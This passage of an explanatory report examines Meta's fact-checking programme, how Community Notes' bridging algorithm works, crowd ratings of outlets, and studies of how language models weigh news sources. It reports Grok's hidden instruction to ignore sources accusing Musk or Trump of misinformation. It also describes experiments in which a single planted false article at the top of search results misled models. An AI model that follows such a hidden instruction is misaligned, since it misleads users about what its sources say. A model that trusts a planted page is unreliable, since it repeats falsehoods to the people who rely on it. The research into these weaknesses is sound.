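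Meta decides what happens to a post after it is rated. It adds a notice to posts with any of the first four ratings, stops recommending them and refuses to run them as advertisements. It also sharply reduces the reach of false and altered posts, and reduces the reach of partly false posts by less. Software applies the same treatment to identical and nearly identical posts, so a single fact check can lead to labels on many copies. Meta generally leaves alone posts that make the same claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true.

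People can appeal against a rating, and the fact-checker can remove it if they correct the post. They cannot take the dispute to the IFCN, whose *Complaints Policy* says it is "not an appeals body", although it can suspend or expel a member that seriously violates the code.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which fact-checkers qualify | The IFCN or its European counterpart |
| Which of them get a contract, and for how much | Meta |
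| Which kinds of post are exempt | Meta |
| Which other posts to check | The fact-checker, often from Meta's suggestions |
| What each rating means | Meta |
| Which rating a post gets | The fact-checker |
| What happens to the post and the account | Meta |

Meta also pays for the work, which makes the fact-checkers dependent on a client that can leave. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he didn't want Facebook to be the "arbiter of truth". The free-speech group FIRE replied that Facebook had become "the arbiter of the arbiter of truth" by choosing the fact-checkers.

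One of Meta's penalties comes close to a source rating. When an account repeatedly posts false or altered content, Meta moves all of its posts, including the true ones, lower in people's feeds for 90 days, according to its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. Pages, groups and websites also lose the right to advertise and earn money. Like Media Bias/Fact Check, Meta judges a publisher by verdicts on its individual claims, so it too misses careless outlets that fact-checkers ignore.

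### Why Meta ended the American programme

Mark Zuckerberg announced the decision on 7 January 2025. Poynter (2025) reports that he called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they created. He complained that complex moderation systems make too many mistakes and censor too much, and described the recent elections, in which Donald Trump won the presidency, as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. The programme closed on 7 April, according to PPC Land's *Meta ends fact-checking program in favor of Community Notes* (2025).

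The charge of political bias has the least support. The politically balanced panels in the research by Mosleh and his colleagues largely agreed with fact-checkers about which sites to distrust. Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, cite this finding and a similar earlier one, and conclude that the fact-checkers were mostly accurate and fair. But this evidence concerns their verdicts, and a fact-checker could rate every post correctly and still pick too many from one side. Outsiders can't easily test for that because Meta never released data on how the programme operated.

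Zuckerberg's claim about trust has more support. Stray and Sneider cite a 2019 Pew survey in which Republicans in particular thought fact-checkers were biased, and a 2023 study in which fact checks were 52% more likely to backfire when they came from someone on the other political side. These findings show that many conservatives did not trust the programme, but they don't show that it destroyed more trust than it created. In 2021 Meta itself reported that 63% of people who had seen its warning screens thought the company applied them fairly.

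The two sides of the censorship dispute were partly arguing about different things. Neil Brown, Poynter's president, answered that fact-checkers "never censored anything" and that "Meta always held the cards". He was right that they had no power to remove posts. Stray and Sneider add that nearly all removals come from Meta's tens of thousands of content moderators and its automated systems, so most of the mistakes Zuckerberg described had nothing to do with fact-checkers. But when fact-checkers rated a post false, they knew Meta would hide it from most of its audience. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed the prospect of fewer moderation errors but still counted fact-checking among the tools that address bad information without censorship. That is true of a label alone, but less clearly so when the label also reduces a post's reach.

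A better argument against the programme was that it was small and slow. Stray and Sneider cite a count of 302 fact checks of American Facebook content in January 2020, or about ten a day. PolitiFact completed 54 of them, only nine within a day of the post's appearance and 23 within a week. Most people who were going to see those posts had probably seen them before the checks were finished. Meta could have paid for more fact-checkers, but that would not necessarily have made each check faster.

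Political pressure probably mattered as well. Stray and Sneider note that Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and agreed to pay about $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump brought. They still think Meta's alternative could turn out better than the fact-checking programme. Persuasion's *Don't Mourn the Fact-Checkers* is more enthusiastic and argues that professionals can still contribute evidence to volunteers' notes, "just not as the platform-appointed arbiters of that truth".

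### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta built its version on X's published code. Volunteers rate each proposed note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the software looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging.

The software starts with a formula that predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

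predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall average is the same for everyone, and leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. The last term, the product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints, covers partisanship. Viewpoints on the same side have the same sign, so their product is positive and raises the prediction, while viewpoints on opposite sides lower it. The note's helpfulness is the support that remains after accounting for the other terms.

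The software fits all these numbers together so that its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. People who rate the same notes in the same way end up with similar viewpoints, without anyone telling the software who is on the left or the right. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note qualifies in X's core model when its helpfulness reaches 0.40, though X has added other conditions over the years. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes one that holds back notes whose viewpoint is too far from the centre. Meta has not published a threshold for its version.

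Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and ten are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1. The overall average is 0.4, and everyone has a leniency of zero.

| | Helpful votes from the left | Helpful votes from the right | Share helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.1 | Hidden |
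| Two-sided note | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | Shown |

For the one-sided note, the formula has to predict 1 for people on the left and 0 for people on the right. If h is the note's helpfulness and v is its viewpoint, then 0.4 + h − v = 1 and 0.4 + h + v = 0. This gives h = 0.1 and v = −0.5, so the note fails. For the two-sided note, the average rating is 0.9 on both sides, so v = 0 and h = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the note passes.

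Until February 2022, X used a majority rule under which a note needed helpful ratings from 84% of its raters, so both notes in the example would have appeared. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reconstructs this rule.

If nobody on the right had rated the one-sided note, the ratings alone could not show whether it was helpful or merely left-wing. A helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0 would fit them as well as 0.1 and −0.5. The software chooses between these explanations by penalising large numbers, and in the settings that Andreou and Sirivianos report, it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint (0.15 × h² against 0.03 × v²). The penalty is 0.054 for the first explanation and 0.009 for the second, so the software selects the second, which treats the note as mostly partisan. Even unanimous support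 from one side therefore isn't enough to give a note a high helpfulness score.

Anyone can check X's calculations, because the company publishes its code and data. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of how X users ask for notes, reports that re-running the algorithm matched 99.7% of the official results.

### How much the notes cover

A strict test leaves most notes unpublished. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites a study of X from January 2021 to January 2025 in which 8.3% of proposed notes reached helpful status, after an average of 26 hours, and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Meta has reported a publication rate of about 6%. *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk*, from Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that the rate on X fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. It also found that having a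 first note published made volunteers slightly more likely to write another, so a falling rate could discourage them.

Whether X publishes a note depends heavily on the note's subject. Andreou and Sirivianos re-fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes on X. They found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. People on both sides dislike fraudsters but often disagree about what counts as misleading on immigration. The system therefore publishes the smallest share of notes on the subjects where people would worry most about a certifier's political bias.

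In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, published by Indicator in September, Mantzarlis (2026) looked for community notes on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as it labelled under its American fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's and needs time.

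Both claims can be true. AFP's list includes only what one newsroom thought worth checking, and volunteers may prefer other subjects, so 3.0% is not the share of all false posts that get a note. Mantzarlis is also not a neutral observer, since he used to direct the IFCN. Still, most people would want a correction system to catch false claims about vaccines, and Meta didn't address that in its reply about volume.

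The number of notes may be less impressive than it sounds. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports Meta's figure of more than 50,000 notes in about a year and a half, or roughly 95 a day. In the European Union, where fact-checkers still work for Meta, the company applied fact-check labels to 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. The European figure is so much larger mainly because software copies each label to matching posts, whereas volunteers have to write and rate a note for every copy. Meta's claim to have doubled the number of labels therefore makes sense only if Meta is comparing notes with original fact checks, excluding copied labels, or if the American programme labelled far fewer posts than the European one.

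The gaps also create a risk for AI developers, because a chatbot might treat a post without a note as one that has passed a check. That would be a mistake on X, where about nine in ten notes never appear. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which people made the same mistake, judging unmarked headlines more accurate when some false ones carried warnings.

### The Oversight Board and the test in Latin America

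Before taking Community Notes abroad, Meta asked its Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its moderation decisions, which countries it should leave out. The Board answered in March 2026. It thought that notes could improve debate and respect free expression, since they add information without removing anything or reducing a post's reach. But it advised Meta to leave out several kinds of country, at least at first:

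- repressive countries, until Meta shows that it can protect contributors' identities
- countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks
- countries in a crisis or a long conflict
- countries where many people struggle to get online.

It also urged caution around tense elections and delay where Meta can't handle the local languages.

The Oversight Board was especially concerned about places where people divide along more than one line. The formula gives each person one viewpoint number, but Indian politics, for example, also divides people by religion, language and caste. If two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority, a false note about that minority can appeal to both and pass.

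Manipulation was another worry. The Board cites research in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting strategically, could suppress helpful notes on X. This has apparently happened on a small scale. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a conspiracy channel on Telegram that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its claims. The note lost its helpful status after being public for about a day. Notes can lose that status because the software keeps updating it as new ratings arrive (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). On Meta's platforms, a note's status can change for two weeks after publication.

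People also have less recourse against a note than against a fact check. When the Board wrote, Meta's users could not appeal a note they believed was wrong, though the company was considering letting them request more ratings.

Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it was implementing the recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed, but did not commit to leaving out any particular country.

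On 9 September 2026 Meta announced a test of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, from Mexico to Argentina. People there can sign up as contributors, but no notes are visible to the public and fact-checking continues for now. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), an AFP report, says that Meta hopes notes will end the need for the fact-checking programme, though the company gave no date. The 16 countries include Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled journalists. The Oversight Board's concern about repressive countries was partly for the contributors, and Meta is already recruiting them, though the test is not a full launch.

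The Board responded in a statement dated 10 September, urging Meta "not to consider community notes a direct replacement for fact-checking", partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. Its March opinion had said that fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes on X cite most, so cutting their funding would also remove some of the volunteers' best evidence. AFP disclosed that it is one of Meta's paid partners in the region, and Mündges, who belongs to the European fact-checkers' network, has a similar interest. But he is right in his main complaint that Meta has not said what publication rate or speed would count as success, or what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

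### Could a crowd rate whole outlets?

Some weaknesses of Community Notes would matter less for source ratings. A note that arrives after 26 hours misses most of a viral post's readers, but an outlet's reliability seldom changes in a day. There are also far fewer outlets than posts, so each outlet could collect many more ratings.

The best-known test is *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, published by Pennycook and Rand in PNAS in 2019. They asked 1,010 Americans from one online panel and 970 from another how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted each one. The sites were a mix of mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published blatantly false stories. The eight fact-checkers whose scores Lin and colleagues used had rated the same sites.

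Democrats and Republicans both trusted the mainstream outlets far more than the hyperpartisan and false sites. The gap was smaller among Republicans, mostly because they trusted the mainstream outlets less. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, every mainstream outlet but one scored above every hyperpartisan and false site. These balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers' scores, higher than most of the correlations Lin and colleagues found between professional rating sets.

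Giving the parties equal weight is close to what Community Notes does. In the worked example, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two sides' average ratings, minus the overall average. Pennycook and Rand did the same kind of calculation, but used people's stated party preference instead of a viewpoint inferred from their ratings.

Under that sum, an accurate newspaper that Democrats trust at 0.9 and Republicans at 0.3 gets 0.6, the same score as a mediocre one that both trust at 0.6. A developer who used the combined score would treat the two papers alike, even though the first may have lost points because of partisan distrust rather than errors.

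The choice of sites also explains much of the high correlation, since telling the Washington Post from a hoax site is easier than ranking two regional newspapers. Like the agreement among professional raters, the correlation is weaker evidence about sites in the middle of the scale.

When Pennycook and Rand left out the ratings of people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at separating good sites from bad. Most people had never heard of the hoax sites and sensibly distrusted them, while those who did know them were more likely to be fans. Unfamiliarity was a useful warning sign in this sample because the good outlets were famous. Americans would give a small trade journal or a Kenyan newspaper the same low marks as a hoax site, because they wouldn't have heard of it either.

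A crowd's skill also depends on the subject. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Bhuiyan and colleagues, who found that crowds' credibility ratings were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to scientists'. A developer could reasonably ask a balanced panel whether a news site is trustworthy, but should not ask it to rank medical journals.

### Does agreement show that something is true?

Agreement between opposing camps directly tests whether a claim is acceptable to both. It is also evidence that the claim is accurate when the camps have opposite biases, because each will reject falsehoods that favor the other.

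Suppose raters on the left accept true notes that embarrass a right-wing politician 90% of the time, and raters on the right accept them 40% of the time. For false notes of the same kind, the rates are 60% and 10%. If the two sides decide independently, both accept a true note 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4) and a false one 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1). With equal numbers of true and false notes, about 86% of those that pass are true, which makes agreement between the sides a good filter. But 64% of the true notes fail, so a failed note might well be accurate.

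Suppose a false note appeals to both sides, perhaps because it blames foreigners, and each side accepts it 60% of the time. It passes 36% of the time, as often as the true note about the politician, so agreement between the sides doesn't help distinguish the true note from the false one.

*Community Notes* (2025), a study of X's Community Notes across languages, cites early research suggesting that published notes tend to be accurate, at least in some fields. However, one study cited by the Oversight Board found that 74% of misleading posts on X with an accurate proposed note never displayed that note to users.

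It is less certain whether bridging picks better notes than a majority vote. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the switch in February 2022 and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but in such a small sample the difference could easily be due to chance. The raters' behaviour changed more clearly. They split less neatly into two camps after the switch, although more of their ratings of one another's notes were negative. Bertani and colleagues describe the new system as trading coverage for broader agreement.

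Agreement also loses value as evidence if people reach it by copying one another. In September 2022 X began to score raters by how often they matched a note's final status, and newcomers need a high enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters in the minority then moved towards the majority. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Some may have become less partisan. But a rater who guesses what the majority will say adds no independent information, and the system can't tell that rater from one who was persuaded.

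It is also unclear which camps have to agree. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X's use of a single number for each person's viewpoint is too simple. Adding a second number improved the predictions noticeably, and a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first number as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided the left from the right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second number, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

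Raters' trust in institutions matters more for outlets than for notes, because rating a source is close to rating how much one trusts an institution. A formula that represents each rater's viewpoint with one number might treat distrust of a national health agency as a sign that the agency is unhelpful, when it reflects a general suspicion of official bodies. A second number would reveal the split but wouldn't settle what to do about it. If a source needed agreement across both divides, people who distrust all official sources could veto the health agency, but if agreement across either were enough, sites that only those people trust could get through.

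X also lets AI systems write notes, while people still rate them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of X's notes from September 2025 to March 2026, and that 18% of their notes reached helpful status, more than double the rate for notes by people. AI accounts therefore wrote about 14% or more of the published notes. Mündges cites Indicator's finding that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Meta says it won't allow AI accounts to submit notes, although people may use AI to help write theirs. A chatbot that used X's notes as an outside check on its answers could be relying on text that a similar model wrote, with human raters as the only independent part.

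A developer who wants a crowd's opinion of outlets would do better to copy Pennycook and Rand's method than X's. Recruiting a politically balanced panel prevents an outlet from sending its own readers to vote, which would be tempting if a score affected its place in several chatbots. Panelists should be able to answer "I don't know this outlet", and the developer should report those answers separately, not count them as distrust. If the political camps disagree sharply about an outlet, the developer should treat the result as "disputed" rather than "unreliable", and somebody still has to check the outlet's stories.

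## AI developers and their models as judges of sources

If a developer uses neither a rating firm nor a crowd, its chatbot still has to favour some sources over others in ranking search results and choosing what to repeat from them. The developer influences these choices through its search engine, its contracts with publishers and its instructions to the model. The rest depends on tendencies the model acquired in training, which perhaps nobody chose.

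### What developers publish and what their chatbots cite

Developers tend to publish general principles about sources, not lists of approved outlets. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. In the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, OpenAI asks its models to draw on reliable sources and to weight each view by the evidence for it. Neither document gives a test for whether a website is reliable, so an outlet can't predict from them how a chatbot will treat it.

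Private instructions can be much more specific. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI, the company behind Grok. An xAI executive blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change.

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) shows which news outlets AI products cite to their users. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3% and the Daily Mail in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, which IPPR calls the country's most popular and trusted news outlet, but Perplexity cited it in 36% of its answers and AI Overviews in 52.5%.

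The study was small. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the questions, so 52.5% is about 32 answers, and the headline claim that ChatGPT uses GB News more than the BBC depends on about three answers. But chance can't explain a gap as wide as 58% against zero.

A judgement about reliability can't explain the BBC's results, because Google runs both the product that cited it most and one that never cited it. IPPR points to licences and blocking. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its pages and threatened Perplexity with legal action in 2025. Blocking is a convincing explanation for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT. The evidence that licences raise an outlet's share is weaker, because the Guardian was also the most cited source in Gemini, at 53%, which a deal with OpenAI doesn't explain. A better test would compare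 an outlet's citations before and after it signed a licence. The low figures for right-leaning papers could also reflect blocking or paywalls rather than their politics.

### How much an outlet's name counts

When a model has several pages to choose from, the publisher's name can affect which one it uses. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on twelve models with coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, which matches articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model saw all three articles on an event and chose one. In some rounds the researchers hid the outlets' names, and in others they swapped them, so that a right-leaning article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

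Swapping the outlets' names noticeably shifted the choices of most of the larger models, so they were not responding to the text alone. Right-leaning articles did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source barely helped, and sometimes made the skew worse. The twelve models tested were small and mid-sized, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, so leading chatbots may behave differently, but the preferences were generally stronger in the larger of the twelve.

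Some reliance on names is sensible. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues found that models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for papers on computer vision. The models were worse at recognising the same source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit the models' reliance on names by imitating a trusted one.

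Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied models that read web pages as images. They made screenshots of six neutral articles, changing only the newspaper's name at the top, using the names of eight outlets. They asked the models whether each page was from "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared the odds of "yes" and "no". Their main model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, favoured "yes" by about 555 to 1 for the New York Times and "no" by about 98 to 1 for the National Enquirer.

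The resulting order closely matched MBFC's ratings, with a correlation of 0.88, but with only eight outlets the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.26. The two clearly disagreed on at least one outlet, the Daily Mail, which the model rated as credible and MBFC does not.

Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one with named sources and public records and the other with anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. The model still answered "yes" for a badly sourced article under a respected outlet's name and "no" for a well-sourced one under the name of an outlet with a poor reputation. It could detect the difference in sourcing, since it answered a direct question about it correctly. The ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across seven models, and the name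 had the larger effect in five of them.

This is less alarming than it sounds because the question was about the news source, and a sensible person would also judge the New York Times more by its history than by one article. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models have learned outlets' reputations, but weaker evidence that they would accept a bad article because of its publisher. Liao and Cao also found that one sentence telling the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%. Khan and colleagues' instruction may have failed because it only told the models what to avoid.

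### Official sources and repeated claims

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of invented tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's profession. They attributed the tables to government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, all invented so that they could test the effect of the kind of source separately from any real outlet's reputation. They showed each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

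Their measure is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

If a model gives claim A a 50% chance without sources, and 60% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports claim B, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. Overall, the 13 models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of them ranked both agencies and newspapers above the other two groups.

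That ranking is reasonable for a birth date or a company's headquarters, but it would be a poor one for the number of protesters the police arrested, which the government has a reason to lie about. The experiment didn't include facts of that kind. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, having any source also mattered far more than the kind of source. The preference for a government agency was 29.6 points over an unattributed claim but only 3.4 over a social media user.

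Repetition reversed the ranking. When the social media version appeared twice, from two different users, all 13 models switched to it, with an average shift of about 34 points. Showing the same user's table twice added no new evidence but still caused a 30-point shift. Putting two users' names above a single copy of the table caused a shift of only 6 points. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed, so a group of websites that copy one another's false story could outweigh a single accurate report.

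Schuster and colleagues largely corrected Gemma 3 4B's sensitivity to repetition by fine-tuning it to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and by adding an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. In one comparison, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the model kept most of its original preference between sources. Developers can therefore correct this kind of flaw, but they have to look for it first.

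### Impossible statistics and planted pages

A page can also look credible because of how it presents its evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four people gave different estimates of the same number, then asked each model for its own estimate. In one example, most of the group put a company's customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%.

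That interval is impossible for the sample of 2,400 customers. The margin of error should be about 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400), or two percentage points either way, so the interval should be roughly 67 times wider.

To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used this formula:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

A model that answers 60% has moved two thirds of the way from 82% to the analyst's 49%, a score of 0.67. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also averaged 0.67 when the analyst gave impossible statistics, and 0.68 when the statistics were valid. Yet when the researchers showed Opus only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, it identified the impossible interval every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was somewhat more careful, averaging 0.48 with impossible statistics and 0.58 with valid ones.

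A plausible description of a method influenced the models a lot, while technical jargon that didn't suit the subject had almost no effect. A hoax site could therefore gain more from a convincing paragraph about its survey than from impressive vocabulary.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for, which no real user could supply in advance. They conclude that instructions produce only general suspicion, because the models that trusted false statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That seems too harsh for Opus, whose score fell to 0.28 for impossible statistics but only to 0.50 for valid ones, a useful gap where there had been almost none.

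Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested how models perform when they do their own searching. They generated four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, about invented people and events so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The models could run unlimited searches. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article, written to suit the question, at the top of the first search results.

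| Model | Correct answers, ordinary search | Correct answers, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

True articles contradicted the false one and were easy to find. A small group of people using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly in ordinary runs and 93% when the false article was present. But GPT-5 hardly searched more with it there, averaging 6.6 searches and page views per question instead of 6.5, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers.

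All the models were from OpenAI, none newer than GPT-5, so current ones may do much better. The false articles were also unusually well targeted. On the open web, Vykopal and colleagues classed only 2% of GPT-5's citations as non-credible. But the experiment does reproduce the case where a site is too new for anyone to know it, so a learned reputation is useless. A rating firm would not have helped either unless it had already reviewed the site.

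### Can a model rate outlets?

A developer could ask a model to rate every outlet directly. Yang and Menczer (2023) tested this in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, which they later updated with newer models. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1. The models agreed well with one another (average correlation 0.79) but only moderately with the combined expert scores of Lin and colleagues (0.50). For comparison, NewsGuard's and MBFC's ratings correlate at 0.81, although on a different set of sites.

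Only 41% of the sites received a score from all nine models. Larger models more often responded that a site was unfamiliar, while smaller ones more often guessed. Five of the nine mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which has the same initials. By default, all the models' ratings leaned liberal. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards that party's outlets, so a developer could change the political balance with one line of instructions.

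*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* gave six models more information, including the text of each outlet's homepage. The researchers compared the models' ratings of 2,286 English-language outlets with NewsGuard's. The models agreed on 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about a third of those unreliable. Like the human raters, the models had the most trouble with the middle of the scale. The same two models called about three quarters of MBFC's "medium credibility" outlets unreliable.

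The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. NewsGuard's verdicts determined which outlets counted as reliable, so the models rated these right-leaning outlets lower than a firm that conservatives already accuse of bias. The researchers attribute the difference to associations in the training text between right-wing language and misinformation, not to political conviction, but the effect on a conservative newspaper left out of a chatbot's answers is the same either way.

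*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* tested how well models could judge a site's reliability from its web address alone. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 and 0.86. Both models achieved most of their score without the homepage, which suggests that they relied heavily on reputation, though it doesn't prove that they ignored the homepages when they had them.

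A model can judge conduct if the developer designs the system for it. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* describes one that never receives the outlet's name. Meta's Llama 3.3 reads each article, checks its claims against Google results, and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. The system then averages the results, giving recent articles more weight:

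weight = 1 / (year of the newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the newest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from nine years before counts a tenth. An outlet can therefore recover from a bad period more easily than if a model relied on the outlet's old reputation. On 60 sites whose articles Llama had not seen in training, the system assigned 92% to the right one of three credibility levels. GPT-5.5, using its existing knowledge of the sites, got 56% right. The comparison favored the system, which had learned from MBFC's ratings of other sites, while GPT-5.5 had received no such examples. Still, the result shows that a model can rate an outlet it did not encounter in training.

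### Copying the raters

The researchers trained and tested that system using MBFC's ratings as the correct answers. In an earlier run, the system rated Fox News as highly credible after seeing a single accurate article. The researchers counted this as an error because MBFC gives Fox News low credibility, but the rating might have been partly right under NewsGuard's scores.

Chatbots have the same problem, though it is less visible. Their training text includes the rating firms' published verdicts, Wikipedia's discussions of sources and years of articles calling one outlet respected and another a conspiracy site. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) prompts a model about each outlet using MBFC's own criteria. If the model agrees with MBFC, the agreement may come from an independent assessment or from MBFC's verdicts in the training text.

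A developer who tests models against a rating firm's list can end up choosing the worse model. Suppose the firm correctly classifies 90% of outlets as reliable or unreliable. A model that has memorised the list agrees with it 100% of the time but is right only 90% of the time. A second model checks articles itself and is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the firm's. It agrees with the firm when both are right (0.95 × 0.90) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10), which comes to 86% of the time.

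Replacing the raters with such a model would also remove the source of new information. If an outlet's new owner fired its reporters and started publishing invented stories, the model would keep rating it by its old reputation until someone investigated and wrote about the change. A fairer test would use outlets whose standards changed after the model was trained, or blind checks of claims, which would also test the rating firms.

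The models' preferences can't come only from the raters. Khan and colleagues found that two models built on the same version of Llama, but then trained further in different ways, ranked sources very differently. They also counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, and the counts didn't predict the rankings. Fox News, for example, appeared often with the phrase but ranked low. A developer may therefore be unable to say why its model prefers one outlet to another.

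### Should developers be the judges?

The best argument for letting developers judge sources is that they can't avoid it. Rating firms have not reviewed most of the websites that chatbots retrieve, so developers' systems have to rank those sites without a rating. A model can read a new site within minutes of its launch, in languages that American raters don't cover. It can also judge an article in relation to the question being asked, as the models did with the medical journal.

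Competition is another advantage. If ChatGPT leaves out the BBC, a user can try Perplexity, whereas a bad score from a rater that every company uses would affect the BBC in every chatbot. IPPR's figures show that chatbots do differ, but much of the difference comes from contracts and blocking. The models' ratings of outlets are much more alike, as the correlation of 0.79 shows. Users also have to know that something is missing before they can look for it elsewhere.

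The main argument against letting developers judge sources is that they have conflicts of interest. They pay some publishers and face lawsuits from others, including the New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. If ChatGPT cited the Times less next year, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was the paper's accuracy, the lawsuit or a change in the software. The Grok episode shows that an owner's personal interests can also affect how a model treats sources. A rating firm has clients to please too, but it publishes scores that people can dispute. The sources a model favors can change with each version, and unless the developer discloses them, a newspaper may notice only a drop in visitors.

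Speed and coverage are good reasons to let a developer's model read unfamiliar sites and flag suspicious articles, but not to let the developer judge how well the model has done. People outside the company could run blind checks on a random sample of the flagged and accepted articles, and the staff who negotiate with publishers should have no say in how sources are ranked.

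## Governments as judges of accuracy

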